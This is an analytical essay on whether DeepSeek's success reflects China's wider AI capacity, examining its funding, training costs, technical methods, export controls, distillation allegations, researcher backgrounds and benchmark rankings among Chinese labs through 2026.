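# Is DeepSeek an outlier or representative of China's AI innovation capacity?

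## How DeepSeek was built and how its success was read

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, who had earlier founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in July 2023, and it took no money from outside investors for almost three years. Few people outside the industry had heard of it until it released two models, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. They performed about as well as leading American models, and anyone could download them for free. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at only $5.6 million.

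On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell sharply. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more chips, but DeepSeek had apparently managed with few. President Trump told Republican members of Congress the same day that DeepSeek's release should be a wake-up call for American industry.

Analysts have argued ever since about how far one can generalise from DeepSeek to China. On the *outlier reading*, DeepSeek succeeded through conditions that most Chinese AI developers lack, above all a rich and patient owner, so a second DeepSeek is unlikely soon. On the *representative reading*, it succeeded through talent, research and industry that China has in general, so several more DeepSeeks are likely.

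A model's abilities depend on its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers and sells access to the models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3 and R1, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. This makes them *open-weight models*, though many people use the looser term "open-source". V3 is a general-purpose model, while R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, R1 made 16 attempts at each problem in training and learned from those that ended in a correct answer. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. US *export controls* have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022,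 which is a large part of why R1 came as a surprise.

### The fund and the laboratory

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which means it trades using mathematical models run by computers. Liang, who had studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, founded it in 2015 and built it on machine learning. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, ranks it among the top four Chinese quantitative funds. The fund was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

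DeepSeek had already upset the Chinese market before V3, when it released V2 in May 2024 at one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, another Chinese startup, cut a price within five days, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba followed. Liang said that DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price. Much of the saving came from a redesign of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the words before it. The new version needed 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. DeepSeek's competitors had been matching its prices since the spring, so Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exaggerate a little when they write in *DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese reactions, that China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

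### What "outlier" can mean

People use "outlier" to make three different claims about DeepSeek, which are easy to confuse. The first is that its result was unusual because no other Chinese lab had built anything as good. The second is that the organisation is unusual in who pays for it and how its staff work. The third is that the inputs to its models were unusual, including the people, the chips and the published research.

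A company can be run in an unusual way and still employ graduates whom any rival could have hired and build on papers that any rival could have read. In that case, only the organisation is scarce in China, and other companies can copy an organisation faster than a country can train a generation of engineers. If graduates and research were scarce, copying the organisation would not help much. An unusual result alone is weak evidence that a company is an outlier, since some company has to come first.

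Chinese insiders were fairly restrained about the result. On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, the venture capital firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek with dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners, who later published a summary. They thought that a lab following others needs about a tenth of the computing power a pioneer uses, because the pioneer has already made the failed attempts. They also thought it was relatively easy to catch up on reasoning models, since the underlying architecture had changed little. They estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, while outsiders had assumed two years. On this account, DeepSeek was early to achieve something that other competent followers could also achieve. The summary does not name the speakers, so it is unclear how many participants held each view.

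### Xu's case for the outlier reading

Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, made the best-known early case against generalising from DeepSeek. He thought that DeepSeek, as an organisation, was closer to a university laboratory than to any technology company, Chinese or American. He based this case on the V3 technical paper and published it in his newsletter just after New Year 2025, before R1 came out, then repeated it in an interview, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*.

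He began with the lack of pressure to sell. He estimated that DeepSeek charged for access to its models at about cost, and it probably had no sales team, so its staff could spend their time on the next model. Later revenue figures support his account. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek had taken in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies revenue of about 48 million yuan ($7 million) in 2025, the year DeepSeek was most famous.

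Xu also pointed to the data centre. The team had run its own since about 2019, well before ChatGPT and the export controls, because a trading fund earns more when its programs run faster on the machines it has bought. Its engineers had spent years tuning software to hardware, and they did the same for language models. They worked below CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming layer, to control parts of the chip directly. Owning the machines also changed daily work. Xu said a researcher at a large company may wait two weeks for the processors to try an idea. Six months earlier, Liang had said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval.

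Xu's last argument was that DeepSeek was free to publish because a lab with no commercial strategy has little to protect and can give away as much as it likes. His own evidence partly weakens his case. He described a generation of Chinese engineers, now in their late thirties and early forties, who grew up on Western open-source software and badly wanted the West to use theirs. If he is right, many engineers in China wanted to publish their work, but few were allowed to.

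DeepSeek prefers to hire people early in their careers. Liang described the staff behind V2 as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. A headhunter said that DeepSeek wanted three to five years' experience at most and passed over anyone with more than eight. Schneider and colleagues, who relay a Chinese newspaper's account of the same preference, say that other AI labs in China hire in a similar way, though DeepSeek's hiring is often cited as peculiar. DeepSeek seems more unusual in how much freedom it gave its recruits. The attention redesign started as one young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek formed a team around it and spent months getting it to work. At the time, according to Liang's interviewer, most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

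According to Xu, Liang tried to raise venture capital for the lab and failed because Chinese venture investors did not want to fund a project so far from revenue. If that is right, the usual funders of new Chinese companies rejected what became the country's most famous AI lab, and DeepSeek exists because its founder could pay for it himself. That would be some of the strongest evidence that DeepSeek is an outlier. But Xu gave no date or source, and The Information reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek had turned down several offers from top Chinese venture firms and technology giants. Both accounts can be true if investors refused early on and made offers only after the lab had a reputation.

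### Why a hedge fund and not Alibaba

China's large technology companies had far more money and staff than High-Flyer, and ByteDance had far more computing power. Participants at the Shixiang meeting attributed DeepSeek's lead over these companies partly to its source of income. They said quantitative trading was in a sense DeepSeek's business model, because the fund had profited from the previous wave of machine learning and could spend the proceeds on the next. They also thought focus had helped, since DeepSeek worked only on language rather than images or sound, while the big companies tried to cover everything.

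Xu and Liang put more weight on what holds large companies back. According to Xu, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent set their model teams targets for financial return, and startups such as Moonshot answer to their investors. Liang said that a big company's existing customers and cash-earning businesses also burden it. He recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and technology companies thought the gap was too wide and turned to applications instead. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek didn't have a chatbot business to protect or product managers pressing for a return on its research.

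I̶n̶siders did not all regard the big companies as weak, however.

The notes of the Shixiang meeting describe their models as capable and suggest that such companies have to keep a low profile and cannot release too often. The participants also likened DeepSeek's research culture to ByteDance's and credited both companies with a very good business model. If they were right, a lab like DeepSeek needs a profitable parent that leaves its researchers alone, but that parent need not be a hedge fund. Another reason for caution is that most of these explanations date from after V3's success, when almost any feature of DeepSeek looks like a cause.

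### Liang's own diagnosis

Liang rarely speaks in public, so both camps rely heavily on the interview he gave in July 2024, five months before V3, to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Asked why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, he said that it was quite an ordinary innovation by American standards, but that people were surprised to see it come from a Chinese company, since most of those "are used to following, not innovating". He said that for thirty years Chinese companies had cared about making money and left the inventing to others. He saw the real gap between China and the United States as one between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two that people often cited.

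Supporters of the outlier reading can quote all of this. Here is the founder himself saying that his company broke with the national habit.

But Liang was just as sure that China did not lack capital or talent. ByteDance and Tencent made large profits by world standards, and everyone on the V2 team was local. He thought that China's best people went unrecognised because so few companies gave them hard problems. In his view, China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people for research. He expected ambitious research to become more common once society had seen some people succeed at it. This is close to the representative reading, except that Liang thought DeepSeek was still unusual in 2024 and would become less so, partly because of its own example.

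Supporters of either reading can therefore quote Liang accurately, one side relying on his view that the organisation was rare and the other on his view that the inputs were plentiful. But his account may be partly self-interested. Xu observed that Liang's interviews always have a recruiting element, and a founder who wants to hire young Chinese engineers has good reason to tell them that the country underrates them.

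### The national success story

Chinese officials and state media treated DeepSeek as a national achievement. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the government's forthcoming work report. Xu thought Liang was probably the only guest who built frontier AI models; others came from science, sport and robotics. The invitation must have gone out before R1 had drawn attention, so officials had already noticed the company. After R1's release, the state-run *China Daily* called it a historical moment for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT in the United States. Business leaders also praised DeepSeek. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, said that its work would shape the nation's destiny.

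If this story is about policy, DeepSeek's finances fit it badly, because the lab had no money from the state or any other outsider when it built V3 and R1. China's industry ministry had set a goal of two or three internationally recognised Chinese open-source projects by 2025, and Xu remarked that the ministry could now count DeepSeek towards that goal whether or not it had played any part. He contrasted the lab with SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which hired experienced engineers from foreign rivals and received state subsidies to catch up with a known technology. In Xu's judgement, the most reliable leak from the symposium was that Liang told the premier he needed more chips.

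DeepSeek's private funding is strong evidence against the idea that industrial policy produced it. It is much weaker evidence against the view that DeepSeek represents what China can do in AI generally, because the researchers High-Flyer paid had come almost entirely from Chinese universities. The funding gives little reason to doubt that other Chinese owners could have hired a similar team.

### Outside money in 2026

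DeepSeek had relied on Liang's money alone until it took outside funding in June 2026. The widely quoted figure of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) comes from The Information, which reported on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company had closed its first outside round at a valuation above $50 billion. Reuters had earlier reported a planned size of about 50 billion yuan from its own sources, in a 4 June story carried by Profit, *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same total as The Information, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026), an AFP story. DeepSeek did not respond to AFP's questions. The figure therefore comes from anonymous sources, though several newsrooms had such sources.

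The round was also only partly outside money, since Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan and everyone else roughly 30 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that commercial investors such as Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. A state fund for the AI industry got voting rights and no lock-up, but it put in only 1 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the round, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

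Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that he changed his mind in April because Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Fortune mentions reports of another motive, which was that rivals were luring away DeepSeek's researchers with stock options. The newsletter China AI Dispatch attributes the change to the need for computing power, and cites a DeepSeek job advertisement for an engineer to plan a gigawatt-scale data centre. The newsletter had admired DeepSeek as the counterexample to the American way of building AI, but concluded that a trading fund's profits could no longer pay for developing frontier models. The new funding is still modest by American standards; Semafor compared it with recent rounds of $65 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI.

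A second funding round followed almost immediately. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 22 October that the round was complete at $15 billion, with a Shanghai listing possible early in 2027. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), published the same day, cites a Shanghai newspaper for the same sum but describes the round as still days from completion.

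None of this changes how Liang paid for V3 and R1, so Xu's explanation of those models still holds. Xu had also given the old structure a good chance of lasting "another year or two", and it lasted about seventeen months. Forecasts that rely on High-Flyer are now weaker. The hedge fund's profits were enough to reach the frontier in 2024 but, in Liang's own judgement, were no longer enough in 2026. Chinese investors, who by Xu's account had once refused Liang, invested billions without getting voting rights. Patient capital for AI research is evidently less scarce in China than it was, at least for a founder who is already famous. An unknown founder with the same plan might still be refused.

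The terms of the June round also protected much of what Xu had thought important. Liang kept control, and management told prospective investors that research would come before short-term sales (Fortune, 2026). That promise would be harder to keep after a stock market listing than after a private round with silent partners. If DeepSeek keeps publishing original work while answering to ordinary shareholders, freedom from investors mattered less to its success than Xu believed.

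## What DeepSeek's costs, chips and training data show

Much of the shock of January 2025 came from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of V3's final training run. Commentators compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending. If DeepSeek had really done the same work for a thousandth of the money, the achievement would be so extraordinary that nobody should expect another Chinese lab to repeat it. A smaller achievement would be easier to generalise to other Chinese labs.

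### The $5.6 million

The number comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market, and counted the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning that turns it into a useful assistant took only 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

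- 2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million
- 2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

DeepSeek's reported total of GPU-hours is plausible, but outsiders cannot fully confirm it because they can verify the model's size but not the amount of text used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on a reported 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish pre-training in the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours from general scaling formulas.

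DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum left out earlier research and trial experiments. The sum also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. Gregory Allen wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that DeepSeek had been perfectly clear about this and that the confusion arose elsewhere.

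The best-known estimate of the full cost comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. SemiAnalysis believed the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. If so, V3's final training run used about 4 percent of them for two months. The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources and includes machines that High-Flyer also used for trading, so it is an upper bound on what the models cost rather than a corrected price for V3.

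Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. DeepSeek published the added cost in *Nature* in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives it as $294,000. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or about twelve days on the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used. If the published figure is right, Patel and colleagues were wrong to suspect that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing needs in January because they were large.

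### Cheap, but on trend

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 cost about what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in effective computing power. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its comparable model. If it spent $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is slightly above the trend.

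Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his factor of two is a personal judgement. Without it, the trend predicts a quarter of the American cost, and V3 is slightly ahead of the trend. Either way, the gap is far smaller than the headlines implied. Allen and SemiAnalysis also placed V3 on the existing trend.

V3 also looks efficient, but not extraordinarily so, compared with the other labs' training figures that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects for governments. Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text, using newer chips. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, a much smaller model than V3, took 2.1 million.

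Amodei acknowledged that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected cost savings. DeepSeek had kept pace with the world's best engineers through about a year of progress, and other Chinese labs seem more likely to do that than to cut costs a thousandfold.

### How V3 saves computing power

An ordinary, or "dense", language model uses every parameter to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides many of its layers into small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the computation of a dense model of its size.

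Google researchers had developed this approach for language models years earlier. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and set some aside to process every token. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek improved on this by giving each expert an adjustable bias, which the router adds to the expert's relevance score before picking the experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the bias goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their answers count, so it harms the model less than a penalty does.

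V2's redesigned attention mechanism made it cheap by saving memory. While a model generates text, it has to keep two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's version stores one short, compressed list per token instead. DeepSeek invented the method, and according to SemiAnalysis it caught the attention of many leading American labs. It mostly reduces the cost of running a model, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices better than it explains the $5.6 million training cost.

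V3's engineers also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, and the standard method scales a whole table of numbers to fit its largest value, so one very large value can cause small ones to be lost. DeepSeek scaled numbers in groups of 128, or in blocks of 128 by 128, so that a very large value affects only its own group. It added up partial results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. It may have been the first in public, but SemiAnalysis reported that leading American labs had trained this way for some time.

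Allen concluded that American companies had already privately discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques, that others were new, and that Western researchers who tried the techniques found they worked. Amodei thought V3 was much more original than R1, which in his view essentially replicated OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But DeepSeek explained its method, whereas OpenAI had kept its own secret. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

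This is more originality than one would expect from Liang's complaint about Chinese imitators. Since DeepSeek published the methods, any competent Chinese lab could soon use them too.

### Did the export controls help or hurt?

The American rules of October 2022 restricted chips based on their processing power and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia responded by creating the H800, slowing the links without reducing the processing power. The US banned that chip too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already had a year to stock up. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered R1's chips before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek also had about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules.

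Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argued that by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales under the export controls, has made a similar argument. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because engineers there are learning to do more with less computing power.

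Allen replied that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency because it saves money with or without export controls, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. He also asked how much further China would have got with unlimited chips. Amodei agreed that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations and credited its very talented engineers.

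The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zhang's point is strongest about which problems DeepSeek's engineers chose to work on. V3's experts sit on many machines, and at first the chips spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote a schedule that lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time. These changes help most on chips with slow links, and Allen himself cites them as evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s. The compressed attention memory and 8-bit arithmetic, however, would be useful on any chip.

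The evidence on how far DeepSeek got favours Allen and Amodei. If a scarcity of chips drove progress, efficiency should have improved faster at Chinese labs than at American ones after 2022, and most at the Chinese labs with the fewest chips. But V3 was roughly on the existing trend, and DeepSeek had more chips than most Chinese startups. This evidence comes from only one lab, and a proper test would compare how much computing power many Chinese and American models of equal quality needed.

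If a chip shortage held Chinese labs back, they should have been willing to pay a lot for extra chips, and there is good evidence that some buyers were. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of sales to China worth more than $100 million. After R1 came out, DeepSeek temporarily had to stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

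Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips, and he has never described the controls as a help. He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results. Allen attributes this to using H800s, although weaker training methods would have the same effect. DeepSeek was also planning a gigawatt-scale data centre in 2026, which it would hardly need if it had learned to do without chips.

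The export controls applied to every Chinese lab, so they cannot explain why DeepSeek was first. DeepSeek's chips might explain it, but Baidu used a cluster similar to V3's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the company trained ERNIE 4.5 on 2,016 H800s. DeepSeek's main hardware advantage was probably the much larger stock of chips it had for experiments, which a new Chinese lab would have struggled to buy after 2023. None of this is evidence that China can make such chips itself, since V3 and R1 ran on Nvidia hardware and, as of January 2025, DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's.

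### Distillation

American companies and officials have also accused DeepSeek of taking a shortcut by training on the outputs of American models. This technique is called *distillation*, and labs routinely use it on their own models. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and DeepSeek openly used R1 to improve V3. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. Helen Toner, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), explained that a lab collects answers from the stronger model and uses them as part of the training data for its own, but cannot steal the whole model this way. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil competitors' models.

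OpenAI made its first public allegation on 29 January 2025, when it told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Allen found the case quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that V3 had been trained on web data and would have absorbed some of this text. The company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o1 also showed users only its final answers, so they could not have copied its full reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not rule out copying but thought other labs' replications had shown that it was unnecessary.

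The allegations of 2026 were broader and more detailed. In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out.

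On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported. Anthropic had meanwhile raised its own count to seven labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them, from which one can work out a daily average:

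| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The short periods may be the busiest ones, so the averages are only a rough guide.

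China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Some independent researchers were also sceptical when American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, citing a lack of evidence and the model's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic competes with these labs, has long campaigned for export controls, and used its findings to argue for stricter ones. Still, its claim goes beyond general suspicion, because it says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

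If the allegations are true, "derivative" describes much of the Chinese sector, including its largest companies. That would not make DeepSeek an outlier, because its rivals would have done the same. It would, however, qualify the view that DeepSeek is representative of China's capacity to innovate, because several Chinese labs could build strong models but would have relied partly on American ones to do so.

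It is uncertain how heavily Chinese labs rely on American models. Anthropic claims that their advances depend "in significant part" on these models, while Toner thought distillation unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Even if each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had run to 10,000 tokens, together they would have amounted to a ten-thousandth of the text in V3's pre-training. But volume alone does not settle the question, because a small amount of good data can make a large difference in the later stages of training. DeepSeek itself taught smaller models to reason with just 800,000 examples.

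Distillation also cannot explain V3's efficiency, which impressed engineers most. Training on a chatbot's answers can teach a model to write better code or solve harder problems, but it does not get more computation out of each GPU-hour. Nor would it have given DeepSeek its method of compressing attention memory or its schedule for working around slow links between chips.

Anthropic's safeguards may eventually show how much the rest depends on distillation. The company said in October that, according to early results, the safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese labs relied heavily on Claude, their next models should improve more slowly. This test may be unreliable, however, because IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI switched to OpenAI's model.

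## Whether other Chinese labs have done the same

If DeepSeek succeeded through talent and research that are widely available in China, most of its staff should have trained at Chinese institutions, and other Chinese labs should have built models about as good. Stanford researchers have studied where DeepSeek's staff trained, and nearly two years of model releases now provide evidence about the other labs.

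### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, listed affiliations for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24 percent) had had an American one at some point, most for a single year. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two later papers. The share with only Chinese affiliations was nearly the same, at 145 of 271 authors (54 percent).

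These figures are rough because OpenAlex has to work out which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters. The American institutions in the 2025 data include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and ORCID, a registry that issues identity numbers to researchers. The data also show Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which is hard to reconcile with what else is known about him. Such mix-ups probably add other people's foreign jobs to researchers' records, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent. But someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything would also count as never having left.

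Foreign experience was also more common among the company's core researchers. Thirty-one people signed all five of the original papers, and half of the 28 with known affiliations had spent time outside China. In the 2026 update, only 10 of the 31 core researchers had spent their whole careers in China. Authors with American ties had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all authors.

Zegart and Johnston's study is good evidence that Chinese institutions can supply most of the staff of a leading lab. It can't show whether DeepSeek's staff are typical, because they were compared only with researchers listed on an OpenAI paper, and only on citations. Showing that would require the same data on Alibaba's or Moonshot's researchers. If DeepSeek had hired most of the few people in China who could do this work, a second lab like it would be unlikely even if all of them had trained in China.

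The finding that most of the US-trained authors went back to China has a similar weakness, since people who write papers for a Hangzhou company will mostly be in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead looked at researchers who had been working at US institutions six years earlier, and found that the vast majority, 87 people, still were.

The closest comparison comes from Kevin Xu, who argued early on that DeepSeek was an outlier. In spring 2026 he spent nine days visiting Chinese labs, and by his estimate his group talked to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading ones. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnected, that "interns" in their mid-twenties did much of the work, mostly doctoral students who stayed for a year or two with full access to data and chips. Most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad. His account is an impression rather than a count, but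 it suggests that DeepSeek's staffing is ordinary for the sector.

### Who has led since R1

No single test ranks all the Chinese labs over the whole period. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the best Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot, the startup that made it, had released the original Kimi K2 that July. DeepSeek regained the lead in April 2026 with V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

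That lead lasted less than two months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) put it seven points ahead of V4 Pro on an index that combines nine tests. MiniMax, another startup, tied with DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model at its release, though by a thin margin. GLM-5.2 fixed 75 percent of a set of real software faults, compared with 74 percent for V4 Pro, but was slightly worse than V4 Pro at rewriting programs in another language.

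Alibaba came first in July on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that compared twelve domestic models, according to 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, was less than a point behind, and ByteDance's Doubao was third, just ahead of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, ranked sixth in the world on LiveBench, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. That was the highest rank for a Chinese model since R1, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). In October Moonshot again moved ahead of DeepSeek, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a revised index from Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek's score on that index is from 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

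| Date | Tester or test | Leading Chinese model | DeepSeek's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CAISI | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | lower |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, open-weight models only | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (51) | V4 Pro (44) |
| July 2026 | SuperCLUE | Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (71.5) | V4 Flash (65.6) |
| September 2026 | LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) | V4.1 Flash (81.1) |
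| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, open-weight models only | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | V4.1 Flash (32) |

Some of these changes in the lead reflect differences between tests. But CAISI alone, using broadly similar methods each time, ranked models from three companies at or near the top in under eight months. If DeepSeek had no peers in China, it would not lose the lead that often.

DeepSeek is now among the best few Chinese labs, and on the October index it was level with Z.ai and well behind Moonshot. It is stronger on price. Artificial Analysis found that a complex workload cost 3 cents with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *中国AI闪电战* (2026). China.com (2026) reports that in early August V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models from many companies.

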